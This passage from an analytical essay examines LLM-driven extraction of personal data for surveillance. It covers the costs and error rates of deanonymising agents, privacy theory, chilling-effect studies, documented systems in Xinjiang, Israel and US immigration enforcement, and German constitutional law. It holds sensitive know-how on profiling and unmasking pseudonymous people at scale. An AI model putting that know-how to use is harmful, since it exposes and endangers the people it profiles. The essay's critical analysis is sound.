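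Checking the profiles would also cost far more than building them. If a person earning the investigators' rate spent one hour on each, a million checks would cost $72 million, at least 18 times as much as the agents in the first row. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the accounts. At that rate, an operator who skipped the checks would get 74,000 wrong names in a million attempts. If full dossiers on a million people contained 100 statements each, and 3% of the statements were wrong, there would be three million false statements. If 13% of those could cause serious harm, the total would be 390,000.

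Namesakes would add to this. Antipov reports that the agent in the December study started with a name and enough other information to distinguish the volunteer from people with the same name. Somebody has to supply that information for each target, and a national population register would contain it. A stranger working from a list of common surnames would lack it, and the agent might then merge details about two people into one convincing dossier.

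Most organisations don't need to profile everybody, and the cost per person matters most to them. An employer with 500 staff could buy short profiles of them all for less than $1,500 in total. Hiring investigators for four hours per employee would cost $142,000, which would deter most employers who were merely curious.

### People who take care to stay anonymous

The most serious objection to the February results is that the people studied were not trying to hide, since they had linked their LinkedIn profiles to their Hacker News accounts. Their names were removed afterwards, but the posts were still written by people who talk freely about their employer and home town. Lermen and colleagues agree that these users are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones.

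They argue that only recall should fall, because a well-calibrated system will decline to answer when the clues are weak and should make no more wrong guesses about careful people than about careless ones. Even if they are right about the wrong guesses, precision would fall as correct ones became scarcer. If the agent still named 25 wrong people among 338 careful users but identified only 50 correctly, its precision would drop from 90% to 67%.

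Tests on deliberately anonymised texts give mixed results. Anthropic, an AI company, published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent 33 of these in which the scientist discussed past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them. Scientists who describe their projects are easy to identify because their papers are public. Lermen and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Nyffenegger and others, in which LLMs often identified people from Wikipedia text, but even the best struggled with anonymised court decisions.

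Deliberate deception did not help much in the one case Paleka and colleagues tried. According to 爱范儿, one volunteer planted a false birth year and home town online and thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent's dossier included a note that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring their identity to a mild degree. The invented girlfriend had the most effect, because the agent spent an extra 5% of its budget looking into her. One volunteer's improvised decoys are weak evidence of what a determined person could achieve.

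Careful people also can't control what others publish about them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a university newsletter that lists scholarship winners. The university has a legitimate reason to publish the names and little reason to take them down later. The colonel's child had apparently been careful too. The objection therefore greatly weakens the claim that LLMs can unmask any pseudonymous account, but it is less effective against the claim that they can profile a person whose name is known.

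### What a small extraction model contributes

The three studies used LLMs that search, reason and write, which is far more than a small extraction model such as Wang and colleagues' CALON does. Evidence about these LLMs could therefore mislead anyone deciding whether small extractors are dangerous.

CALON could do some of the first task, since it finds stated personal details with moderate accuracy. But it returns only words from the text, so it can't make the kind of inferences Staab and colleagues studied, such as placing the blogger in Melbourne.

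The closest evidence on linking is Lermen and colleagues' comparison of methods. Extraction and search without reasoning found 26.3% of people at 90% precision, about half as many as the full system. At 99% precision, it found only a tenth as many as the full system. A small model would probably do worse, because in this test an LLM wrote the profiles and a separate commercial model compared them. The adapted Netflix method more closely resembles a fixed schema. It recorded 332 yes-or-no attributes for each person, such as particular cities, companies and programming languages, and ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. A richer schema might do better, but typed fields evidently lose much of what makes a person recognisable.

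The test on film fans points to the same conclusion. An LLM extracted records of films, ratings and dates from the posts, and the old and new methods differed only in how they matched these records. At 99% precision, the old method found no users and the new one found 2.8% of them, so good extraction was of no use without good matching.

An organisation that already holds people's messages often does not need to link them to individuals. An employer's email archive is sorted by employee, and a telephone company's records by subscriber, so an extraction model can add each detail to the right person's file. Extraction is also far cheaper than using an agent. If each of 100 million people wrote 1,000 sentences a year, processing them at CALON's measured speed would take one data-centre processor about 10,000 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this would cost $480,000, or about half a cent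 per person. The files would contain many errors and few reliable records of events.

Such an organisation could also screen everybody with an extractor and then use an agent to investigate the people flagged. In the earlier terrorism example, about 101,000 people were flagged. Ten hours of an investigator's time on each would cost about $73 million at the rate in the December study, while agents could write full dossiers on all of them for about $10 million. The outside evidence in a dossier could clear some people who had been wrongly flagged, but the search for it would expose the family, relationships and home addresses of 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

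## What counts as surveillance, and where extraction is used for it

Someone who compiles a dossier from public pages can argue that this is not surveillance, because anyone could have read those pages. A police force that buys location records from a data broker can argue much the same. Whether they are right depends on what counts as surveillance, and on whether people keep any claim over text they have published or data that a company has sold. Evidence for Premise 4, that organisations often undertake such uses without adequate justification, must also come from real cases, and governments have confirmed far fewer of these than critics suspect.

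### Surveillance and mass surveillance

In *Surveillance Studies*, the sociologist David Lyon (2007) defined surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Under this definition, an employer who searches staff messages every week for union members is carrying out surveillance, and so is a hospital that checks its records daily for patients at risk of sepsis, but a colleague who happens to read the sentence about Dr Keller and her union is not. The definition covers both good and bad uses. It also does not restrict where the details come from, so a systematic search of public posts or bought records counts as much as a wiretap.

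The word "attention" in the definition is difficult to apply because agencies store far more text than their staff can read. Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued in the Washington Post in 2005 that computers cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and sifting data, since a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the sifting keeps most private messages away from human readers. This argument is strongest for a filter that discards whatever doesn't match. An extraction system leaves a record about each person it finds, so an official who never opens the messages can still learn who belongs to a union.

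Ball (2026), who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency then seemed overwhelmed by what it collected. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the recordings. If surveillance requires attention, much of this collection was only potential surveillance, and cheap extraction could make it real.

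Mass surveillance covers people whom nobody individually suspects. Officials and critics disagree about whether to judge a programme by its targets or by everyone whose data it collects. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the American government does not consider its foreign-intelligence programmes "mass domestic surveillance" because they do not target Americans. Under one of these programmes, Section 702, the NSA had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025. It also collected the messages of Americans in contact with those targets, and has refused to estimate how many. Under another programme, the NSA stored virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas, keeping each one for 30 days.

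Judging a surveillance programme by its targets makes little sense once a model can read everything the programme has collected. Just Security points out that American rules on searching Section 702 data apply when an analyst types in an identifier, such as an American's name. But an analyst can ask an LLM who is organising a protest without entering a name. The model can return a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", and may have to examine everybody's messages to do so.

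### Text that is already public

The simplest defence of reading public posts is that their authors published them. A person who announces a protest wants strangers to read the announcement, and it would be odd to forbid a police officer to read what every neighbour can. Intelligence services call this open-source intelligence. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* defines it as intelligence from "publicly or commercially available information", which includes both newspapers and records bought from a broker.

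The argument is much weaker for bought records, because few phone owners know that an app has sold their location data, whereas the author of a post chose to publish it. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes using AI to piece together location data, social media posts and other records as a form of mass surveillance. Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its model Claude to analyse bought data about Americans.

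Critics object to extraction even from public posts. One objection is based on practical obscurity, the protection people get from the effort of finding scattered facts. The best-known statement of the idea is the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, a businessman, arguing that arrests and convictions were already public in local files. The court ruled against them, reasoning that a search through courthouse files around the country differs greatly from a single computerised summary.

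AI agents can now do much of that searching cheaply, which removes the practical obscurity people relied on. A defender of surveillance can fairly reply that nobody designed this protection, that it also sheltered people with something to hide, and that search engines had already weakened it. Showing that people were entitled to it takes a further argument.

The second answer, aggregation, does not depend on cost. Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) uses the term for combining facts that reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose a woman asks online about parking near a fertility clinic, mentions that she has given up running, and offers to swap her early shifts. Each post reveals little, but together they suggest that she is having fertility treatment, which she has not told her employer.

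American courts have accepted something like this argument for location data. In *Commonwealth v. Augustine* and *Carpenter v. United States*, judges held that police need a warrant to track someone's phone for an extended period. Epstein (2026), who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, cites both cases in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* to rebut the claim that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public. The cases do rebut that claim as a general rule, but they don't settle whether police may compile someone's public posts, because phone owners don't publish their location records.

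Aggregation also has no natural threshold. If reading two of a person's posts is harmless and compiling 2,000 is not, somebody has to set a limit somewhere in between. Any limit will look arbitrary, but it can still be useful, as speed limits are.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the third answer. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she analysed a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and the terms on which it is shared. When Keller tells a clinic meeting that three union members have measles, the recipients are colleagues who may need to protect patients. If an extraction system passes the same fact to an employer compiling a list of union members, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of the meeting whether or not the words were hard to find.

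Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity works well for bought data, because a person who shares a location with a weather app does so to get a forecast. Public posts are harder, since people disagree about which norms govern them. Norms also change with practice, so a government might make monitoring posts seem normal by doing it for long enough. To account for this, Nissenbaum also judges a new practice against the purposes of the setting. If patients stop confiding in doctors because the police read medical notes, the practice damages medicine even if everyone has come to expect it.

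These answers apply to the systematic collection and reuse of public posts, which extraction makes easy, but they do not show that it is wrong to read a single post.

### Evidence that surveillance silences people

People who fear that someone is watching may avoid lawful speech or reading, which researchers call a chilling effect. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when the public suddenly learned from Snowden's leaks how much data the NSA collected.

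*Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the leaks, depending on the method of comparison, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Penney could not randomly assign who heard about the leaks, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, may have raised the earlier views used for comparison. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a similar but smaller effect on Google. Across 282 search terms in 11 countries, searches fell for those that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

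For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment with 255 participants. She reminded some of them that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to comment when they thought their opinion was unpopular, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The study measured what people said they would do, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than the two studies of traffic.

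Ball reasonably questions how much any of this matters. He writes that after some initial outrage at Snowden's disclosures, most people shrugged and life continued largely unchanged. A drop in visits to a few dozen articles is compatible with that. The effect is probably much larger where the consequences are severe. In Xinjiang, in north-west China, police check people's phones without explanation, and many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided communicating anything of substance. These interviews cannot provide a percentage, and they concern a whole system of repression. Automated reading would be only part of that system.

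### Documented systems

Three technologies are easy to confuse in accounts of surveillance. Keyword matching finds text that contains chosen words. Database matching links or flags records that already have fields, such as a name or a car registration. General-purpose extraction produces such fields from free text on request. The table separates them as far as the evidence allows.

| System | Material it uses | Output | Technology | Decision that follows | Evidence |
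|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's policing platform | Officials' forms, phone checks, sensors | Flags on individuals | Mostly fixed rules | Questioning, detention | Strong for flags and detentions |
| Social media monitor pitched to Chinese authorities | Public posts | Calls to protest, political discussion | Open-weight LLM | Reports to officials | Sales text and code; use unconfirmed |
| Israeli army's smaller language models | Intercepted conversations | Translations, labels, suspects | Specialised language models | Arrest | Several anonymous insiders |
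| Israeli army's LLM | The same | Answers about individuals | LLM trained for the purpose | Unknown | Development confirmed; use unconfirmed |
| ELITE, US immigration enforcement | Rap sheets, warrants | Addresses | Commercial LLMs | Where officers look for people | Official record |
| US immigration tip line | Tips from the public | Summaries | LLM | Which tips staff handle first | Official record |
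| US visa screening | Social media accounts | Signs of support for banned groups | Undisclosed AI | Loss of a visa | Press reports |
| British intelligence agencies | Public and private data | Sentiment, relationships, possible targets | Undisclosed AI | Unknown | Inference from documents and statements |

The two American immigration tools are the only uses of general-purpose models on text about individuals confirmed in official records. One extracts addresses and the other mainly summarises. The worst documented abuse, in Xinjiang, relied on much simpler technology.

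### Xinjiang's policing platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data on people throughout Xinjiang, home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the app that officials use to communicate with IJOP. The app prompts them to record details such as a person's height, blood type, political affiliation and use of any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. The central system adds data from checkpoints, cameras and phones. It then sends officials to investigate people who, for example, use more electricity than normal or drive a car registered to someone else.

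Much of this appears to work through simple rules of the form "if a, then b". Officials also type descriptions of suspicious people and events, which a language model could in principle process. But Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, so how the central system analyses its data remains largely unknown. People did most of the extraction. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families, and the officials entered what they learned into apps.

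Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the IJOP had apparently flagged. Officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. The entry for one woman, "Ms. T", lists her offence as links to sensitive countries and records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

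Other evidence suggests that the list is genuine. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives, and two experts on the region judged that the list appeared authentic.

Chinese authorities justify the surveillance as a defence against terrorism, separatism and extremism. They say they arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, and that the technology targets criminals "with precision". The Aksu list is strong evidence against the claim of precision. It gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and it alleges no act of violence in those cases. About four in five of those people were listed because they were related to someone else, for example a person who had downloaded forbidden material.

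An official who worked with the system gave Human Rights Watch another reason to doubt it. Local arrest quotas led officers to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, exhausted officials stopped doing the checks properly. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. Automated reading of reports and messages might remove the accidental protection that officials' fatigue or pity provided. That is a reason to fear general-purpose extraction in such a place, but not evidence that the police were using it.

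### Monitoring tools described to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes the closest published match to the scenario that Weidinger and colleagues feared in 2021. The users of a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, wrote sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool read posts and comments on sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit, partly to find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and report them to Chinese authorities. The users also claimed to have sent findings to embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

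One of the accounts also used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. The code most often referred to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that fits on an ordinary gaming computer. A user can give such a model a new extraction task in a sentence, so this is effectively general-purpose extraction. But OpenAI could not see whether anyone had deployed the code, and a sales pitch is weak evidence of what a product does.

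A later report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), describes similar plans. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. This second plan needs only database matching, because booking data is already structured. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. A third user asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia, and it returned only public information that did not include the organisers' names.

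OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who edited status reports about campaigns against dissidents. According to one report, 300 people worked on such operations in a single province. Another claimed that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight LLMs. The reports also mentioned AI for monitoring and profiling. OpenAI found online traces of several of the harassment campaigns, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, which makes the user more credible in general. However, OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used the models.

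Another group of users, who wrote like people connected with China's police, asked ChatGPT for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send risk alerts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) reports that ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

These four reports over 16 months are good evidence that people close to Chinese authorities want general-purpose extraction for political monitoring. They cannot show how common this is, because OpenAI sees only people who use ChatGPT, not those who rely entirely on downloaded models. OpenAI also has a commercial and political interest in contrasting "democratic AI" with China's, although it states clearly which claims it could not verify.

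Using a local model is not suspicious in itself. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, some researchers recommend open-weight models for police work because running them locally keeps an investigator's queries private.

### Intercepted Arabic

Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, holds a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes two uses of language models on these conversations, with different evidence for each.

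The unit already uses smaller models to transcribe and translate spoken Arabic, classify information and search for keywords. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another described a model that picks out people who use words suggesting "troublemaking". Officers then choose suspects for arrest. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month term without charge or trial.

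Much of this work is translation and classification, and translation may matter most. Commanders in the West Bank can now read intercepted conversations in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for the unit's linguists. The sources said arrests had become significantly more frequent, though they gave no figures. One said a commander sometimes simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area". As in Xinjiang, the people who use the output care less about its accuracy when they are under pressure to make arrests.

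The second use is an LLM that could answer questions about particular people, such as whether two of them had ever met. Three security sources confirmed that the unit was developing it, and an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader described it in a public lecture. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether anyone had deployed it, so it counts as a confirmed plan.

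The project also provides evidence on premise 2. The officer said that existing models could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The unit therefore trained its own model on about 100 billion words, partly from the conversations of people who were not suspected of anything. The general-purpose models available when the project began had not transferred easily to the dialects the unit needed.

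A source familiar with the work cited preventing shootings as one use, but said the same tools could also track human-rights activists and Palestinian construction. More than a decade ago, former members of the unit testified that they had collected information on people's debts, illnesses and sexual orientation for use in blackmail. They did this without an LLM, but an extraction model could extract the same kinds of information about many more people.

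The army declined to answer detailed questions, but said it uses technology through a "rigorous process led by professionals" to ensure that intelligence is as accurate as possible. The journalists relied mainly on unnamed insiders, whose accounts outsiders cannot easily check. Separate evidence supports the claim that the store of calls exists. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Microsoft ordered an external inquiry into the unit's use of its cloud, then withdrew some storage and AI services.

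### US immigration enforcement

The clearest official record of general-purpose extraction is the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory of its AI systems. The entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes ELITE, a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has deployed. To help officers find people, ELITE uses commercial LLMs to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, where an address may be hard to read or appear in no fixed place. DHS expects this to save time and give officers better leads, and lists review by officers as a safeguard.

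ELITE's AI component extracts only one kind of detail from documents the government already holds, so the inventory entry is not evidence of a search through the population's messages. 404 Media's *ELITE the Palantir App ICE Uses to Find Neighborhoods to Raid*, which draws on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reports that ICE uses the wider system to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Epstein, citing the same outlet, adds that the system shows possible targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a confidence score for the address.

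Palantir, the American company that makes ELITE, specialises in linking databases, and most of these functions could work without a language model. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. People give that department their addresses to obtain health care or benefits, so using them in a raid is a clear breach of contextual integrity, whether or not it is lawful. But software can copy an address from one database to another without reading any text. ELITE therefore depends more on a decision to share data than on general-purpose extraction.

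DHS presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a category that brings extra safeguards, but then determined that it was not. The inventory's classification is open to question because an extracted address can send armed officers to a family's door, and a wrong address could seriously harm people who have nothing to do with the case.

ICE also uses an LLM to summarize tips from the public. According to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, the model adds a short summary to each tip submitted online so that staff can find urgent cases sooner. Analysts therefore get their first impression of a possibly false accusation from the summary, before they read the tip itself.

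The inventory is useful but may be incomplete. FedScoop, an American news site, reported that Palantir first appeared in the 2025 edition, although people had long assumed DHS was a customer. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that in February 2025 the inspector general found the department had initially left 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reports.

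The evidence on visa screening is much thinner. In early 2025 the press reported that the State Department would use AI, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke", to review the social media accounts of student visa holders and revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. This would be an important case because the programme uses public posts and can lead to expulsion. But the reports do not establish whether the AI extracts records, classifies posts or matches keywords. This matters because an LLM can often distinguish a student who praises Hamas from one who condemns it, and keyword matching cannot.

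Epstein makes the stronger claim that Palantir and another company, Babel Street, use machine learning to pick out "suspicious activity" such as criticism of the Trump administration. He is a campaigner summarising other people's reports, and the official inventory entries on ELITE and the tip line describe no such function. His claim should count as an allegation until a contract, a user or a technical document supports it.

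### British intelligence agencies

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, investigates how intelligence agencies use AI, with Britain as its main example. The campaign group concludes that agencies "appear to" use it to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. It thinks the technology can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

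The cautious wording is appropriate, because the group had to work from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. For example, a government investment fund for security technology received an extra £330 million in 2025, but its remit covers dual-use technologies in general. The strongest evidence comes from the agencies. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA wrote that their staff used AI for summarising and for finding "key information in a sea of data". This confirms that the agencies used AI, probably including generative AI, on intelligence material, but it does not show whose data the staff searched or what happened to anyone as a result.

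Secrecy makes this evidence hard to weigh, because an agency with a large extraction programme might release the same vague statement as one with a few experimental chatbots. Privacy International reasonably treats the secrecy as a problem in itself, since people cannot challenge a system they don't know about. But the secrecy does not prove that the agencies have built everything the technology makes possible.

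### What the agencies gain

The benefits agencies report are mostly time savings. DHS expects faster searches for addresses and quicker handling of urgent tips. The heads of MI6 and the CIA also mentioned using AI to test the security of their own operations. These gains are plausible and fit the evidence that LLMs extract simple details well from short documents.

There is much less evidence for claims about preventing violence. Ball recalls that when Congress asked the NSA to justify its mass collection after Snowden's leaks, the agency could cite little more than a single donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He argues that the agency could collect far more than it could analyse, and that AI has removed this limit. If he is right, the NSA's poor record may underestimate what the same data could reveal today. It would also mean that people's main protection after 2013 was the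 agency's inability to analyse all the data it had stored.

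## What would justify a deployment, and what the law requires

Whether an agency can show that its surveillance works doesn't settle whether the agency obeyed the law. Premise 4 is a different claim, that organisations often use extraction on people without adequate justification.

### Deployment without justification

An organisation deploys a system without justification if it puts the system to use and lacks any of the following:

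1. a stated aim that is legitimate
2. evidence that the system serves that aim
3. a showing that milder means would fail
4. review by someone independent of the people who want to use the system

Only the first item depends mainly on values. Two people who disagree about immigration policy can still agree on whether an agency measured its tool's results or let an outsider examine them. The test is imperfect, because a useful system fails it if the operator never gathered the evidence, and a determined organisation can produce thin paperwork for a harmful one.

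An unjustified deployment may also be unlawful, secret or inaccurate, but any of these can occur without the others. Where labour law is weak, an employer may lawfully search staff emails for union members without a legitimate aim. Police may be fully justified in secretly tapping a suspect's phone under a judge's order. An outbreak monitor can misread many posts and still serve its purpose, since health officials act on totals. Even a perfectly accurate list of a government's critics serves no legitimate aim.

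The known deployments fall short of this standard in different ways. The American government's inventory entry for ELITE, which extracts addresses for immigration officers, states an aim but relies on expected benefits, and the department that uses the tool was also the one that decided the tool was not "high-impact". Officials in Xinjiang said they aimed to prevent terrorism, but the leaked list of detainees undermines their claim to have served that aim. Outsiders can't tell whether the British intelligence agencies lack evidence or have classified it. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of deployments, so these cases show that unjustified deployment happens but not how often.

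### The human-rights test in three cases

Judges who apply human-rights law ask similar questions in a set order. Courts divide the steps somewhat differently, but the usual sequence is:

1. **Legality:** a published law authorises the measure, clearly enough for people to foresee when it might affect them.
2. **Legitimate aim:** the measure serves a purpose such as public safety or health.
3. **Necessity:** the measure works, and no milder one would work as well.
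4. **Proportionality:** the benefit outweighs the intrusion on everyone whose data the system processes.
5. **Safeguards:** there are limits on access and retention, independent supervision, and a way to challenge mistakes.

If a health ministry ran an epidemic model like Parekh and colleagues' on public posts, it might need a new law, because one that only obliges doctors to report cases would not clearly authorise this. The aim would clearly be legitimate. Necessity depends on what else is available, since early warnings from posts add more where few people get tested than where laboratories report every day. The ministry doesn't need names, so a version that discards them early has a good chance of passing the remaining steps. A version that keeps them would probably fail on necessity, because the less intrusive version works equally well. The main safeguard would be a rule that denies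 the police access to the underlying posts.

In the second case, a witness tells police that a particular man is planning an arson attack, and they want to search his messages. Criminal procedure normally provides the legal basis, and preventing arson is a legitimate aim. The search is necessary if questioning him would only warn him. It also exposes the people who write to him, but it reaches far fewer innocent people than a mass search. An extraction model can reduce the intrusion if its schema covers only targets, dates and fuel purchases, and officers never read the rest. A judge could approve the schema along with the warrant. The assessment changes completely if the police instead use a model to search everybody's messages for signs of the plot.

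Scoring the posts of all visa holders does much worse. A person can't foresee the consequences of a post if the government does not disclose what lowers the score. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim and punishing lawful opinions is not, but a category such as "support for Hamas" can serve both aims. To show necessity, the government would need evidence that posts predict violence. Attackers are so rare that it could hardly gather this evidence, and most of the people flagged would be innocent. Investigating individuals on specific grounds would be less intrusive. Even if the scoring worked to some extent, every visa holder would have reason to keep quiet about politics, and those wrongly flagged could lose their studies or jobs. An appeal would help them but would not fix the other problems.

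### Why a decision about one person needs a source passage

Even if a system is right 95% of the time, an official can't tell whether a particular record is wrong without seeing the text it came from. If a record wrongly lists Dr Keller as having measles, the official can see the error immediately by reading the original sentence. Without that sentence, Dr Keller would have to prove that she was healthy.

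American intelligence agencies already have rules of this kind for finished reports. Two directives require analysts to document where each claim came from, describe how credible the source is, and separate what they know from what they infer. Readers must also be able to check the sources. Just Security doubts that LLMs can meet this standard, because their answers come from patterns in a huge body of training text and may change when somebody repeats the question.

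The objection is strong against a chatbot that answers from memory, but weaker against extraction from a supplied document. Software can store the position of each phrase that CALON copies from a document. A developer can also make an LLM quote the passage behind each field and use a simple program to check that the quotation appears in the document. Just Security acknowledges that tying a model to a fixed set of sources might help, but describes the method as unproven in intelligence work.

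Inferences, such as the Melbourne blogger's age, need more than a quotation to support them. An operator can list the clues and state the inference separately, so that the person can dispute either. In *Responsible application of artificial intelligence to surveillance*, Clarke (2022) argues that if software gives no reasons, an auditor or judge can't check its result, and the organisation can avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. He calls for ways to contest decisions and for checks that they are reasonable and proportionate.

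Even a false source passage, such as a colleague's invented accusation, gives the accused person something specific to answer.

### The German ruling of February 2023

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has worked out in detail how these principles apply to automated police analysis. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws that let police link separate databases and search them together. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that Hesse was the first German state to buy Palantir's Gotham software. Hesse's police used the platform built on it, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used the power its law granted.

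The Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional, but its summary of the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), shows that they passed the early steps. The judges accepted that preventing serious crime was a legitimate purpose and that analysis could help. They also found analysis necessary, because it could produce leads that milder methods could not produce equally well. The state governments had argued that police faced growing streams of data in many formats and could not search them by hand in time. This standard of necessity is fairly easy to meet, since the judges accepted a plausible account of what analysis can do and did not demand measured results.

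The laws failed on proportionality. The court treated analysing data as an interference with people's rights separate from collecting it, because combining stored facts can produce new knowledge about a person and even come close to a full profile. That interference affects everyone whose data the police process, including people who are not suspected of anything. It becomes more serious with more data, more complex methods, deeper insights, a higher risk of error or discrimination, and links that are harder to retrace.

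The more serious the interference, the stronger the grounds the police need:

| Severity of the analysis | What it must protect | Grounds the police need |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, such as open searches of unlimited data | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | An identifiable danger |
| Less serious, because the law limits data and methods | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
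| Less serious, for the same reason | Particularly weighty interests | Possibly less than an identifiable danger |
| No deeper insight into people's lives than police could realistically gain by hand | The purpose behind the original collection, or a comparable one | Rules on reuse of data may be enough |

In German law, an identifiable danger requires facts that already point to a particular kind of harm and to the people involved, though the harm need not be imminent. The authority that collected the data may reuse it for the same task and to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court asks whether police could lawfully have collected the data again for that purpose.

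The Hesse and Hamburg laws set almost no limits on data or methods. They allowed data mining, self-learning systems and searches for mere statistical anomalies. The court judged the laws by what they permitted, so the governments could not defend them on the ground that technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. This reasoning is particularly relevant to general-purpose extraction, because police can buy a model to find addresses and later use it to extract people's political views.

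Police in Hesse had described a narrower practice of running an analysis only after a crime or suspected crime and then predicting similar crimes. The court found that this practice still did not require an identifiable danger. It let Hesse keep using the power until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers had to explain in writing, for each case, why the conditions were met and why the chosen data was suitable. They could not use information from phone taps, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive methods.

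The ruling is some of the best evidence for premise 4, since police carried out thousands of analyses a year under a law without adequate limits. But the judges reviewed the law, not individual searches, many of which may have had good grounds. The case was also about linking police databases, not specifically about extracting facts from free text.

### What German lawmakers did next

The ruling did not stop automated analysis. Bäuerle points out that the court demanded changes to the law instead of a ban, as it had in nearly three dozen earlier cases on the information powers of security agencies. A wave of federal and state legislation followed.

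Critics argue that the new laws repeat the old faults. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, observe that the court showed lawmakers how to reduce the intrusion, mainly by choosing which databases to include, and that lawmakers have made little use of this advice. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that police merge data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before anyone runs a search. He considers the laws unconstitutional on this ground alone, because they set no time limits for storing the data and no conditions for adding it to the pool.

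GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, has taken further complaints to the court. *Black box Palantir* describes its challenge to a Bavarian law that lets police use a program based on Gotham. In it, GFF argues that the police are monitoring people who have never been under suspicion. GFF (2025) argues in the complaint that lawmakers must settle essential matters clearly in the statute. The complaint presents one side's case, and a ruling would show how much of the 2023 judgment's detail binds lawmakers.

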